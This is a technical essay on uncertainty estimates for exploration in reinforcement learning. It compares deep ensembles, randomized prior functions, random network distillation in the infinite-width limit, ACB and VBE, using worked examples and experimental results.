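If the members of an ensemble train on the same labels, their disagreement has to come from their random starting weights. The members will disagree only if those weights affect where training ends. Suppose five linear regressors predict the prices of flats by ridge regression. The penalised loss is strictly convex, so it has a single minimum. Gradient descent takes all five members to that minimum, and they predict the same price for every flat, even one unlike any in the training data. Their disagreement therefore gives no indication of where data are missing.

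Without the penalty, squared loss is still convex, but if the data leave some direction undetermined, many weight vectors minimize it equally well. Each member stops at the one closest to its starting weights. In the bandit where the program has tried only (1, 0), the members end up with the same first weight but keep their different starting values for the second, so their predictions match for (1, 0) and differ for (0, 1).

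A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, and many settings of the weights fit the same labels. *Contextual Similarity Distillation* (Zanger, Van der Vaart et al., 2025) gives the usual informal explanation that deep ensembles work because networks with different random initializations tend to end in different minima of the loss, which give more varied predictions on unseen inputs.

Researchers interpret this variety differently. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) reports that Fort and colleagues attribute the success of deep ensembles to their coverage of different functions, while Wilson and Izmailov argue that the ensembles approximate a Bayesian posterior. For very wide networks, the exact answer is that members can disagree without reaching separate minima, and that an ordinary ensemble is close to a Bayesian posterior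 but not equal to one.

### A fixed random function in each member

Starting weights are an indirect way to produce disagreement, because training may remove their effect. Osband and colleagues instead add a random network pₖ to each member k and keep it frozen while the rest of the member trains. Each member can also train on its own noisy or resampled copy of the data. The user can directly control the disagreement before any data arrive by multiplying pₖ by a constant.

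In a linear model, adding a fixed random function and penalising the size of the trained part is equivalent to penalising the distance from random starting weights. In neural networks the two methods differ, and Osband and colleagues tested both on an N × N grid. The program starts in the top left corner and falls one row per step, moving left or right. Each move to the right reduces the total reward by 0.01/N, and only reaching the rightmost column adds a reward of 1. The best policy always moves right and gets a total of 0.99, while every other policy gets zero or less. Random exploration needs on the order of 2ᴺ episodes, which is about 10¹⁸ for N = 60.

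All the ensembles had 20 members and learned much faster than random exploration, but they scaled to large grids only when they had added functions. Their learning time then grew roughly with N³. Penalising the distance from the starting weights brought little or no benefit. Osband and colleagues suggest that a penalty on a large network's weights may have little control over its outputs, which matter for the decision. This is a reason for caution about methods that rely on such a penalty, including the neural-network version of ACB. In another test, where the program had to swing up a pole and balance it, only the ensemble with added functions ever earned a positive reward.

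### Disagreement as the error on a random target

Let y be the list of training labels and x a new input. A linear fitting rule predicts Ay at x, a weighted sum of the labels, where the weights A depend on the inputs but not on the labels. Ridge regression is a rule of this kind, and so is the posterior mean of a Gaussian process. Suppose that the trained part of each member follows such a rule. It has to fit what remains of the labels after subtracting the values of pₖ at the training inputs X, so the output of member k at x is

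A(y − pₖ(X)) + pₖ(x) = Ay + [pₖ(x) − Apₖ(X)].

All members share the term Ay. The term in square brackets is the error that the same rule makes at x when its target is pₖ instead of the real labels. The variance of the ensemble therefore equals the variance of the error on a random target.

For example, suppose there is one training input, with label 10, and A is 0.7. One member's random function equals 1 at the training input and 2 at x, so its output at x is 0.7 × (10 − 1) + 2 = 8.3. Another member's function equals 1 and −0.5 at the same points, so its output at x is 5.8. Changing the label from 10 to 100 raises both outputs by 63 and leaves the gap between them at 2.5.

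Burda and colleagues noted this link for the case where all labels are zero, and interpreted each output of the RND networks as one member of an ensemble with shared parameters. If the rule is linear, the link also holds for nonzero labels.

If each member also trains on labels with its own noise εₖ, its output contains the further term Aεₖ. Ordinary RND has no corresponding term, which is why its error doesn't reflect the number of visits. Adding the same noise to the random target's labels restores the match between RND's error and the ensemble's disagreement.

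### Infinitely wide networks

An infinitely wide neural network follows a linear rule if its weights have the appropriate scale, whereas an ordinary network doesn't, because the labels influence the features it learns. Zanger and colleagues use the infinite-width case in their 2026 analysis to compare RND with ordinary deep ensembles, whose members have no added functions. Two kernels, functions that assign a number to each pair of inputs, determine how the infinitely wide network behaves.

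The initial kernel κ(x, z) is the covariance between a randomly initialized network's outputs at x and z. Each output of a wide network is a sum of many small random terms, so by the central limit theorem an untrained network is a draw from a Gaussian process with covariance κ.

The neural tangent kernel (NTK), written Θ(x, z), is the inner product of the gradients of the network's output at x and at z with respect to the weights. It determines how much the output at x changes when a gradient step changes the output at z. In an ordinary network, Θ depends on the random initial weights and changes during training. In a wider network, each weight has to move less to fit the labels, and Jacot and colleagues showed in 2018 that in the limit of infinite width, Θ stays constant during training and depends only on the architecture and the scale of the initial weights.

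Suppose gradient descent uses all the data at every step and the steps are very small. The output f(x) then changes at the rate −Θ(x, X)(f(X) − y). At the training inputs, the gap f(X) − y shrinks exponentially to zero. Adding up the changes at x gives the trained network,

f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X)),

where f₀ is the network before training. One can check the plus sign at a training input, where the kernels cancel and the output becomes f₀ + y − f₀ = y. The main text of the 2026 paper has a minus sign here, but the derivation in its appendix agrees with the plus.

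Writing A for Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ turns this into

f(x) = Ay + [f₀(x) − Af₀(X)],

which is the earlier equation with the member's own untrained network in place of pₖ. An infinitely wide network therefore already contains a random function that works like the one Osband and colleagues add. The loss has the shape of the trough described above, because there are far more weights than labels, and a member's starting weights determine where along the trough it stops.

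Since f₀ has covariance κ, the variance of the ensemble at x is

V(x) = κ(x, x) − 2Aκ(X, x) + Aκ(X, X)A′.

In the infinite-width limit, the ensemble's disagreement does not depend on the labels, so even if an ensemble is trained only on zeros, its members still disagree away from the data. Osband and colleagues' warning that such an ensemble may predict zero everywhere therefore applies to networks of finite width.

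A small example shows how the kernels work together. Let there be one training input and one new input. The initial kernel κ is 1 for each input with itself and 0.6 between them, and Θ is 2 and 1.4. Then A = 1.4/2 = 0.7, so whenever training raises the output at the training input by 1, it raises the output at the new input by 0.7. The variance at the new input falls from 1 before training to

V = 1 − 2 × 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.7² = 0.65.

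### The factor of two

The same formula describes the predictor in RND, with the target network g supplying the labels. If the predictor starts as u₀, then after training it is u(x) = u₀(x) + A(g(X) − u₀(X)). Subtracting g(x) gives the error

u(x) − g(x) = [u₀(x) − g(x)] − A[u₀(X) − g(X)].

The error has the same form as an ensemble member's random part, with u₀ − g in place of f₀. The predictor and the target start as independent random networks with the same covariance κ, so u₀ − g has covariance 2κ. The error is therefore normal with mean zero, and its expected square is twice the ensemble variance, or 1.30 in the example.

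Zanger and colleagues' theorem for networks with several outputs equates the ensemble variance with half the squared error. Their equation for a single output omits the factor of one half, although their proof sketch for that equation divides by two. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by defining the RND error as half the squared gap.

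Because of the factor of two, error bars that use the square root of the mean squared RND error as the standard deviation are 41% wider than the ensemble's. The factor makes no difference to a program that only ranks inputs or divides its bonuses by their standard deviation.

The factor also depends on how the two networks are initialized. If the target's outputs are twice as large as the predictor's, u₀ − g has covariance κ + 4κ = 5κ, so the expected squared error is five times V. Subtracting the predictor's initial output makes the predictor start at zero, so the target is the only source of randomness and the factor is one.

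In an ensemble with added functions, each member's starting weights and function pₖ are both random. If pₖ has the same distribution as an untrained member, the ensemble's variance is 2V. So in the infinite-width limit, ordinary RND matches this kind of ensemble without any correction.

### Output heads and ensemble members

RND networks usually have many outputs, or heads, whose errors are independent in the infinite-width limit. The average of K halved squared errors then follows the distribution

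V(x) χ²(K)/K,

where χ²(K), the chi-squared distribution with K degrees of freedom, is the distribution of a sum of K squared independent standard normal variables.

An ensemble needs K + 1 members to give an estimate with the same distribution as RND with K heads. The true mean is unknown, so the ensemble measures variance around the average of its members, and estimating the mean this way uses up one degree of freedom. For K = 1, an ensemble of two estimates the variance as (f₁ − f₂)²/2 and RND with one head estimates it as (u − g)²/2, where each formula compares two random functions.

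The distribution also shows that small ensembles give unreliable estimates. The relative standard error is √(2/K), as it is for the root-mean-square estimate with K noise regressors. This error is 71% for an ensemble of five or RND with four heads, and the estimate is below half the true variance 26% of the time. To match the 6% error of RND with 512 heads, an ensemble would need 513 separately trained networks, while RND needs two networks with a wide last layer.

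Dependence between the heads reduces this advantage in finite networks. The distribution also applies to one input at a time. The same heads supply the estimates at every input, so when an estimate is too small by chance, the estimates at similar inputs are probably too small as well.

### Why an ordinary ensemble is not a posterior

The ensemble variance V uses κ for the initial randomness and Θ for the weights A, so it has the form of a Gaussian process's posterior variance only if κ and Θ are multiples of each other. In general they are not, and He et al. conclude that an ordinary ensemble of wide networks trained on squared loss does not sample from a posterior.

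The difference between the kernels comes from the hidden layers. A network's output is a weighted sum of the activations in its last hidden layer, so its gradient with respect to those weights is the activations themselves. The inner product of the activations for two inputs gives κ. The gradients with respect to the earlier weights give the rest of the NTK, Θ − κ. In the example, this part is 1 for each input with itself and 0.8 between the two inputs.

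There are therefore two posteriors to compare with, one for each choice of prior.

| Quantity at the new input | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of an ordinary ensemble | 1 − 2 × 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.7² | 0.65 |
| Expected squared RND error | 2 × 0.65 | 1.30 |
| Posterior variance with prior κ | 1 − 0.6² | 0.64 |
| Posterior variance with prior Θ | 2 − 1.4²/2 | 1.02 |

Training only the last layer from a random start gives the posterior with prior κ, as Lee and colleagues observed. The two kernels are then equal, and A becomes 0.6. The drawback is that the earlier layers learn nothing from the data.

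Training all the layers gives an expected squared error of 0.65, slightly above the posterior variance of 0.64, because it puts a weight of 0.7 on the training label and the best weight is 0.6. This agrees with the theorem of Ciosek and colleagues that the expected squared error is never below the posterior variance. RND's error of 1.30 is far above 0.64 mainly because the predictor's own random initialization adds another 0.65.

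Under the prior Θ, the posterior variance is 1.02, which is larger than the ensemble variance. The posterior variance is also larger in general, and He and colleagues prove that their Bayesian ensembles are more conservative than ordinary ones in the infinite-width limit. The ratio of the two variances depends on the input. It is 1.57 at the new input in the example and 2 at an input unrelated to the training input, where both kernels are zero, the posterior variance is 2 and the ensemble variance is 1.

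Zanger and colleagues describe the posterior with prior Θ as the exact posterior of an infinitely wide neural network, but this description depends on the choice of prior. If one believes that the true function looks like the output of a network with random weights, the prior is κ and the posterior variance is 0.64. The prior Θ belongs to the linear model that approximates the network during training, with one feature for each weight. The two priors are equally Bayesian, and neither necessarily describes flat prices well.

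### A target that produces posterior samples

An ensemble can match a posterior with prior covariance Θ if the missing randomness is added at the start. A method by He and colleagues does this by drawing a second set of random weights, setting those of the last layer to zero, and taking the inner product of these weights with the gradient of the untrained network at x. In the infinite-width limit, this gives a random function with covariance Θ − κ, independent of the untrained network. Each member adds its own such function to its output and keeps it fixed during training. The member therefore starts with covariance κ + (Θ − κ) = Θ, and its variance after training is exactly the posterior variance.

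Zanger and colleagues use the same function as the target in RND. The predictor's initial output contributes κ and the target contributes Θ − κ, so the initial error has covariance Θ. In the example, this is 2 for each input with itself and 1.4 between them, and the expected squared error after training is

2 − 2 × 0.7 × 1.4 + 0.7² × 2 = 1.02,

the posterior variance, with no factor of two. The target uses the predictor's initial gradients, but it still starts out independent of the predictor. For any given predictor, the second set of weights makes the target average zero, so the two are uncorrelated, and in the limit uncorrelated Gaussian processes are independent.

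The error now matches the posterior in its whole distribution as well as its variance. This makes it possible to draw posterior samples in three steps:

1. Estimate the posterior mean, Ay, with a network trained on the real labels.
2. Pick one of the K heads at random.
3. Add that head's error to the estimated mean.

With a label of 10, the posterior mean at the new input is 7, and each head adds a normal error with standard deviation 1.01. Using the same head at many inputs gives one sampled function, as Thompson sampling requires in each round. A modified RND model with K heads provides at most K independent samples. Sampling also requires a good estimate of the mean, Ay. An ordinary trained network deviates from Ay by a random amount with variance 0.65, which would shift all the samples together. Subtracting the network's initial output removes this shift in the infinite-width limit.

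These formulas assume exact observations. If the labels are noisy, the noise variance has to be added to the diagonal of Θ(X, X) before the matrix is inverted. With a noise variance of 1, the posterior variance in the example is 1.35 after one measurement and 1.22 after two at the same input, and it approaches 1.02 with further measurements there. He et al. reproduce this effect in training by adding noise to the labels and penalizing the weights, following Osband et al.

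Standard software can compute the modification's inner product with the gradient without storing the gradient itself, and He and colleagues describe the extra computation and memory as negligible. They report that their ensembles closely match the exact posterior when it is available and can outperform ordinary deep ensembles on unfamiliar data in both regression and classification.

### The numerical check

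In the earlier experiment with ten training points, Zanger and colleagues tested both equivalences on finite networks. They labelled each point with the sum of its three coordinates minus twice their product, and drew another 5,000 inputs for testing. They trained 512 separate networks on these labels and one RND model with 512 heads on its random targets. All the networks had two layers and were trained with full-batch gradient descent.

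As width increased, the ensemble variance and the RND error became closer, even at practical widths, and more strongly correlated across the test inputs. The same happened with Bayesian ensembles and the modified RND. Some difference has to remain at any width because each estimate has a relative standard error of about 6%, so two estimates of the same variance typically differ by about 9%.

The experiment confirms the algebra, but it is an easy case. It uses only ten inputs in three dimensions, which are very different from a stream of game screens, and its two-layer networks, trained on full batches, nearly meet the conditions of the theory. The agreement might be worse for deep networks, small random batches or large datasets.

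The theory leaves out feature learning, which is its most important difference from practice. In the limit, a network's features never change, so an ensemble trained on prices and a predictor trained on random targets use the same kernel. In a network of ordinary size, the price ensemble can learn that a damaged roof matters and a change of wallpaper doesn't. Training on random targets provides no signal for this distinction. The errors of the ensemble and the predictor can then differ systematically, and the proofs don't bound the difference. Zanger and colleagues say it is an open question how finite networks that learn features behave, and note that any deviations from the equivalences must arise because the limit's assumptions don't hold.

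The theory also assumes a fixed dataset and training that runs to completion, but during online exploration a game-playing program keeps adding screens and trains only briefly on each. Its RND error therefore includes some error that further training would remove, and an ensemble trained on the same stream would have a different amount of this error.

### Estimating ensemble variance with a single model

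The infinite-width theory also leads to estimates that don't need random targets. Calculating the posterior variance for the prior Θ directly requires inverting the matrix Θ(X, X), which has one row and one column per training input. *Contextual Similarity Distillation* replaces the inversion with an ordinary regression. For a new input x, it labels each training input z with the similarity Θ(z, x) and trains a network, whose initial outputs are near zero, to predict these labels. The network's prediction at x is Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ Θ(X, x), and subtracting it from Θ(x, x) gives the variance.

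In the example, the only label is 1.4. The prediction at the new input is 0.7 × 1.4 = 0.98, and the variance is 2 − 0.98 = 1.02. Because no quantity in this calculation is random, the estimate cannot be too small by chance. However, 1.02 is the variance of a Bayesian ensemble of the kind that He and colleagues build, while an ordinary ensemble has a variance of 0.65.

Training a new network for every x would be far too slow. The practical version trains a single network that takes x as a second input, and relies on it generalising to unseen values of x. It also computes the similarities from the gradients of the last layer alone, which in a wide network gives κ instead of Θ. If the regression still trained all its layers, the estimate in the example would be 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.58, which is lower than every variance in the table. The method is exact only when it trains a new network for every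 x, so the usefulness of the practical version has to be judged from experiments.

Zanger and colleagues trained classifiers on one of four sets of small images and tested whether their uncertainty was higher on the other sets and on distorted images. They report the probability that an unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a familiar one. This probability was 92.3% for an ensemble of 3 networks, 94.0% for an ensemble of 15, 94.4% for RND and 96.6% for the new method. Using altered copies of the training images as additional values of x raised the new method's score to 98.2%.

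RND's score is close to that of the larger ensemble, as expected if both estimate roughly the same variance. This is weak evidence for the equivalence, since the score depends only on how a method ranks images, and the theory concerns squared loss, not classification. The new method may outperform the ensemble of 15 networks partly because it has no sampling error, while an ensemble of that size has a sampling error of 38%. The new method's approximations could also have helped by changing which images count as similar.

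### Uncertainty about long-term value

All the variances so far are for a single prediction, such as the price of a flat. Reinforcement learning often requires the uncertainty in the value of an action, which is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it under some policy. A familiar action can lead to an unfamiliar situation, in which case RND gives the action a small error even though its value is uncertain.

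In *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, Zanger and colleagues change the training so that the error includes later uncertainty. They treat the random target g as if it were a value function and calculate the rewards that would make it correct. For an action a in state s, followed by action b in state t, this artificial reward is

g(s, a) − γg(t, b),

where γ is the discount factor. The predictor u then learns values from these rewards in the usual way, by moving its output for (s, a) towards the reward plus γu(t, b). If the data cover everything the policy does, the only consistent solution is g, and the error disappears.

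Suppose a program has data on a chain of states but has never tried action b in the third state, and the policy would take that action. The predictor has no data to correct its value there, so some error e remains. The second state's value depends on the third's, and substituting the artificial reward gives an error of γe in the second state and γ²e in the first. With γ = 0.7, the squared errors are 49% and 24% of e². Fully trained RND would have no error in the first two states, because the program has data on both.

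Zanger and colleagues prove that, in the infinite-width limit, these errors match the variance of an ensemble of independently trained value functions. The model again has one fewer head than the ensemble has members. They tested the method on grid-world tasks learned from fixed data, where a program scores best if it rejects the tasks it cannot perform. A single model performed about as well as a large ensemble.

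## Exploration bonuses in deep reinforcement learning

A program can explore by adding an uncertainty estimate to the rewards it receives, or directly to the estimated values of its actions. RND and the neural-network version of ACB add it to the rewards, while a newer method, Value Bonuses with Ensemble errors (VBE), adds it to the values. The choice matters most for actions the program has never taken, because a bonus added to a reward can raise an action's value only after the program has taken that action.

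### States, actions and values

A program observes a state s, such as a game screen, takes an action a, receives a reward r and observes the next state s′. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions. The action value q(s, a) is the expected discounted sum of rewards from taking a in s and then following the policy.

Programs often learn these values by temporal-difference learning. After each step they move q(s, a) towards r + γq(s′, a′), where γ is the discount factor and a′ is the action the policy would take next. A reward therefore raises the values of earlier actions one step at a time.

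A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that computes a value for each action, and the program usually takes the action with the highest value. Double DQN is a variant that reduces overestimation of these values. To explore, such programs often take a random action with a small probability ε (ε-greedy). PPO, the method that RND and ACB originally used, instead trains a policy network that outputs a probability for each action, from which the program draws its action.

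### The neural-network version of ACB

In a bandit, ACB receives a list of features for every option. A game supplies only pixels, so Ash and colleagues use the derivatives of the policy network's output with respect to its weights as each state's features. Two states have similar features if a small change in the weights would affect the output similarly in both. Wahab (2023), in *Value Bonuses Using Ensemble Errors For Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, traces these gradient features to active learning, where a program chooses which examples to have labelled.

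These features drift as the policy network trains. Ash and colleagues slow the drift by computing the features from a second copy of the network. After each update, the copy's weights move a small fraction α of the way toward the policy's current weights. If α were 0.01, the copy would take 69 updates to reflect half of a lasting change in the policy's weights.

An ensemble of 128 linear regressors predicts noise from the features, and the bonus for a state is the largest squared prediction in the ensemble. In Wahab's pseudocode, the program plays for a fixed number of steps and computes the bonus for each new state. It then makes several training passes over the batch. In each pass, it trains the policy on the rewards and bonuses and trains the regressors on new standard normal labels.

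To keep the bonus from fading too quickly, the program computes it from a running average of the regressors' weights and uses a strong penalty (λ = 1,000) to pull those weights towards their initial values. If the fit were exact, the width of a single feature with value 1 would be 1/√(λ + n) after n visits. The first 99 visits would then reduce the width by 90% with λ = 1, but by less than 5% with λ = 1,000, where halving it would take 3,000 visits.

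This calculation assumes that the initial weights have variance 1/λ, here 0.001. Wahab's pseudocode specifies only a standard random initialisation. The public code, *Anti-Concentrated Confidence Bonuses (ACB)*, uses the PyTorch library, whose default for a linear layer with d inputs gives the weights a variance of 1/(3d). For a million features that is about 0.0000003. If the initial variance is v, the variance of the fitted weight after n visits is

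(λ²v + n)/(λ + n)².

With the default v and λ = 1,000, the variance would rise to 0.00008 after 100 visits and peak at 0.00025 after 1,000. A feature that the program had never seen would then get the smallest bonus. Anyone who reimplements ACB can avoid this by setting the initial variance to 1/λ.

### Departures from the proved algorithm

The regret proofs cover the bandit version. The table lists what changes in the version for games.

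| Part of the method | Bandit version | Version for games |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Fixed and known | Derivatives of a policy network that is still training |
| Training data | Everything seen so far | The latest batch of play |
| Labels | One per visit, kept or redrawn | New ones in every training pass |
| Fitting | Exact least squares | A few gradient steps, with averaged weights |
| Random start | Artificial examples | Penalty on distance from random initial weights |
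| Bonus | Largest absolute prediction, times β | Largest squared prediction, divided by a running standard deviation |
| Use of the bonus | Added to an option's estimated reward before the choice | Added to the reward after the action |
| Choice of action | Highest total | Random draw from the policy |

A constant multiplier cannot correct for squaring the prediction. The regret proof requires the best option's bonus to be at least β times its width. If the bonus is instead c times the squared width, it meets this requirement only while the width is at least β/c. As data on the option accumulate, the width can fall below β/c, which makes the bonus too small for the proof.

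Drawing new random labels in every pass over a batch makes each visit to a state count several times. If the program makes four passes, a state visited once gets four labels. Without a penalty, an exact fit to their average would typically be half the size of a fit to one label. The effect is greater in programs that store old steps and train on them repeatedly, and Wahab suggests that it may be important to draw the noise once per step of play instead.

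The ensemble's 128 regressors are enough if the theory for fresh labels applies, since the formula 4 log(T/δ) gives 80 for T = 20 million steps and δ = 5%. However, the formula assumes fixed features and exact fits, which the game version lacks, so the evidence for this version has to come from experiments.

### ACB on eight Atari games

Ash and colleagues compared ACB with RND on eight Atari games, with five runs per game. When the programs learned from bonuses alone, the comparison also included ICM, which rewards a program for errors in predicting the next state. ACB was broadly competitive with the other methods. In their conclusion, they acknowledge that ACB did worse than RND on Montezuma's Revenge, but they don't give scores there, so how much worse is unclear.

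The public code extends an existing implementation of RND, and a single option switches between the two bonuses, so differences in score are less likely to come from unrelated parts of the program. Five runs are few for such games, though, given how much RND's average on Montezuma's Revenge changed with new random seeds.

The runs were also short. According to Wahab, ACB trained on about 20 million steps from 128 parallel copies of the game, while RND originally trained on about two billion frames. If each step covers four frames, as is common in Atari experiments, ACB trained on about 4% as many frames. The comparison is therefore better evidence about early learning than about the scores either method would eventually reach.

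### Bonuses that come only after a visit

Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026) object in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that a reward bonus cannot prompt a program to take an action for the first time. They call the missing property first-visit optimism.

Suppose a program has taken the left action in some state 99 times and has never gone right. The estimated value of going left, including bonuses, is 0.1, and the network's estimate for going right happens to start at zero. If the program always picks the action with the higher estimate, it goes left again, although going right would earn a bonus of 1. It never receives that bonus, so it never learns that going right is worth trying.

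The bandit version of ACB has first-visit optimism because it computes a bonus for every option before choosing. In the game version, the bonus depends on the screen that follows the action, which the program has not seen when it chooses. The separate value function for bonuses that Burda and colleagues introduced with RND does not solve this problem, because it learns only from bonuses the program has already received.

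The objection is weaker for PPO, which samples its actions and so will sometimes go right by chance. It is also weaker when actions share weights in a network, because a high bonus for one action can raise the estimates for others. The problem is clearest when the program always takes the highest-valued action and learns about each state separately.

### Learning a random value function

VBE computes its bonus from the current state and action, so it can give an untried action a high value. Each ensemble member has a fixed random network f(s, a) as its target and a predictor with the same architecture.

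Instead of having the predictor imitate f directly, as in RND, Wahab and colleagues train it to learn f as a value function, so that its error includes uncertainty about later states. They use the same artificial reward as Zanger and colleagues in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (2025),

R = f(s, a) − γf(s′, a′),

where a′ is the policy's next action. Wahab had already described this reward in his 2023 thesis.

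To see why it works, suppose a program follows a fixed policy through the pairs (s₀, a₀), (s₁, a₁) and so on. The discounted sum of its first n artificial rewards is

[f(s₀, a₀) − γf(s₁, a₁)] + γ[f(s₁, a₁) − γf(s₂, a₂)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[f(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) − γf(sₙ, aₙ)].

Every term except the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes to

f(s₀, a₀) − γⁿf(sₙ, aₙ).

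If f is bounded and γ is below 1, the last term goes to zero as n grows. If the episode ends, the discount at the final step is zero, so the term is zero from that step on. In both cases, the value of (s₀, a₀) equals f(s₀, a₀).

For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and f takes the values 3, 5 and 2 over a three-step episode. The artificial rewards are 3 − 4.5 = −1.5, then 5 − 1.8 = 3.2, then 2. Their discounted sum is −1.5 + 2.88 + 1.62 = 3, which is the value of f at the first step.

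The sum does not depend on which states follow, so randomness in the game does not make the correct prediction random. Once the predictor equals f everywhere, its training target R + γf(s′, a′) equals f(s, a) at every step.

VBE's bonus b(s, a) is the largest absolute difference between predictor and target among the k members. The program takes the action with the highest

q(s, a) + c b(s, a),

where c is the bonus scale. It learns q from the game's own rewards, without any bonus added. To limit computation, it trains one randomly chosen member per step, so training costs about twice as much as Double DQN alone, whatever the ensemble size.

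The construction resembles the bootstrapped DQN of Osband and colleagues, in which each ensemble member contains a fixed random function. Wahab and colleagues show that, for a fixed policy, the trained part of such a member learns from the real reward minus a scaled version of the same artificial reward. Bootstrapped DQN picks one member at random and follows it for an episode, so an untried action looks attractive only if that member's random function has a high value for that action. In VBE, the action looks attractive if the predictor and target differ in either direction.

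The telescoping argument shows that f is the correct value function, but not that training will converge to it. Convergence results exist for fixed policies and particular kinds of model, while VBE's policy changes during training. Wahab and colleagues report that the bonuses always went to zero in their experiments, but they know of no theorem that guarantees this.

### Covering a grid without rewards

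The clearest test of first-visit optimism uses DeepSea, the grid on which Osband and colleagues tested their random functions. On an N × N grid, the program can reach N(N + 1)/2 of the cells. Wahab and colleagues removed all rewards and counted how many different states each method visited in 10,000 episodes, with five runs per method. Every state had its own feature, so learning about one state gave no information about the others.

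They rebuilt ACB and RND on Double DQN for this test. The table uses the counts from Wahab's thesis, which describes the same experiment.

| Method | States visited, grid size 30 | States visited, grid size 50 |
|---|---|---|
| VBE | 465 | 1,275 |
| Bootstrapped DQN with random functions | 465 | 922 |
| VBE with predictors that imitate f directly | 386 | 884 |
| RND | 313 | 588 |
| Single DQN with a random function | 209 | 418 |
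| ACB | 161 | 313 |

VBE reached every state on both grids, while on the larger one RND reached 46% and ACB 25%. The version that imitates f directly helps separate the effect of first-visit optimism from that of passing uncertainty back from later states, because it has only the first. On the larger grid, it visited 296 more states than RND, and learning f as a value function added another 391.

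When Wahab and colleagues ran the original PPO versions of ACB and RND, whose random choices sometimes lead to untried actions, both methods covered much more of the grid. ACB eventually stopped finding new states, while RND kept finding them but did not cover the whole grid within 10,000 episodes. The lack of first-visit optimism therefore matters less for the original versions, though random choices did not fully make up for it here.

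### How many members optimism requires

VBE covered the whole grid with a single ensemble member, although the paper's guarantee of optimism at 95% confidence requires at least eight. The guarantee applies to the start of training and specifies how large c must be for an action's value plus bonus to exceed a chosen level q_max with probability 1 − δ.

The proof assumes features of length 1 and n weights per output, each drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1/n. The initial action value then has variance 1/n. The error of each member is the difference between two such random numbers, so its variance is 2/n. Applying the lemma of Ash and colleagues to the largest of k errors gives, with probability at least 1 − δ/2,

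b(s, a) ≥ √(π/n) √L, where L = log(k/2) − log log(2/δ).

The remaining δ/2 covers the risk that the action value itself starts too low. For δ = 5%, that value is above −1.96/√n with probability 97.5%, so it is enough to choose

c ≥ √(n/π) (q_max + 1.96/√n)/√L.

Proposition 3 in the paper divides by L, but its proof requires dividing by √L. For δ = 5%, L is positive only with at least 8 ensemble members and exceeds 1 only with at least 21. With 8 to 20 members, the printed condition requires a larger c than necessary, which is safe. With 21 or more, it allows a c that is too small.

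The next table shows the required c for q_max = 1 and n = 50, which is the width of the hidden layers in the paper's smaller experiments. The last column uses the exact distribution of the largest error instead of the lemma.

| Members | Condition as printed | With the square root | Exact distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No guarantee | No guarantee | 204 |
| 8 | 63 | 18 | 7.1 |
| 20 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 4.6 |
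| 128 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 2.9 |

The mistake hardly matters for the paper's VBE experiments, which use at most 20 members. But with 128 members and the printed value of 1.8, the total would exceed q_max only about half the time instead of 95% of the time.

The lemma needs at least eight members, but the exact column shows that the method can work with fewer. A single member can provide the same optimism if c is large enough, but it needs an impractical scale of 204 to compensate for the chance that its error is close to zero.

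A program exploring without rewards doesn't need this much optimism. According to Wahab, its behaviour depends entirely on the exploration method, so the bonus has no reward-based value to overcome. When every state has its own feature, trying an action reduces its error but leaves the errors of untried actions unchanged. The program switches to an untried action once the tried action's error falls below the untried action's error. A small initial error therefore only delays the first visit, so one ensemble member can be enough.

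Rewards change this, because the agent then has to weigh an untried action against the estimated values of the others. On DeepSea with rewards, only the largest ensemble tested (20 members) worked well on all grid sizes. This loosely fits the theory, since reaching the goal on the largest grid requires 50 moves to the right, and a 95% guarantee for all of them at once needs at least 16 members if the 5% chance of failure is split equally among the moves.

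But the experiment used c = 1, well below the 5.1 in the table. Ensemble size also affects how long the bonus lasts, because the program trains only one member per step, so each member of a 20-member ensemble trains on a twentieth of the steps. A bonus that fades more slowly could explain the result just as well as greater initial optimism could. Training every member at every step would show which explanation is right.

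### Four tasks with rewards

Wahab and colleagues next compared the methods on four small tasks:

- Mountain Car, where an underpowered car receives a reward only for reaching its goal on a hill
- Puddle World, where movement is noisy and puddles on the way to the goal carry large penalties
- River Swim, where the program can easily collect 0.005 downstream but has to struggle against the current for a reward of 1
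- DeepSea, now with its original rewards

The first three tasks had 30 runs of 50,000 steps each, and DeepSea had five runs of 10,000 episodes each. For each method and task, Wahab and colleagues chose the ensemble size from 1, 2, 8 and 20 and the bonus scale from 1, 3 and 10.

VBE learned fastest and finished best on all four tasks. ACB and RND failed to learn Mountain Car, where the program gets no reward until it succeeds, but did better in Puddle World. RND was also competitive in River Swim. On DeepSea, ACB failed and RND didn't find the best policy in most runs. A single DQN with a random function nearly matched the bootstrapped ensemble on every task except DeepSea, which suggests that the other three tasks don't require a large ensemble.

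The usual version of River Swim is flawed as a test. Its large reward lies at the high end of the input range, and randomly initialised networks of the type used here often return higher values for larger inputs, so an untrained network already tends to favour the correct direction. Wahab reports that deep reinforcement learning programs solved this version trivially, for the wrong reason. Wahab and colleagues reversed the input to remove the advantage.

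VBE's advantage is less uniform with linear models on hand-made features. With these models, ACB and RND kept up with VBE in Mountain Car as well as Puddle World, but still failed in River Swim and DeepSea. Bootstrapped DQN slightly outperformed VBE on DeepSea. The linear versions of ACB and RND also lack first-visit optimism, so its absence can't fully explain why the neural-network versions failed in Mountain Car.

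The results on DeepSea also depend on the policy whose value the program learns. In the main experiments, each update uses the next action a′ with the highest q, without a bonus. Uncertainty about an action that looks poor doesn't reach earlier states, because the update never uses that action. Wahab and colleagues also tried an optimistic a′, which maximises q plus the bonus. With this choice, VBE generally did worse, especially with several members, but ACB and RND learned DeepSea quickly and outperformed VBE.

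They attribute this to the linear layer's bias term, a constant added to the estimates for all states. Under optimistic updates, momentum in the optimiser kept increasing this constant, so the estimated bonuses rose even for untried actions. This gave ACB and RND a kind of first-visit optimism that neither method was designed to have. In the coverage test, which used no bias term, the effect was absent and both methods failed.

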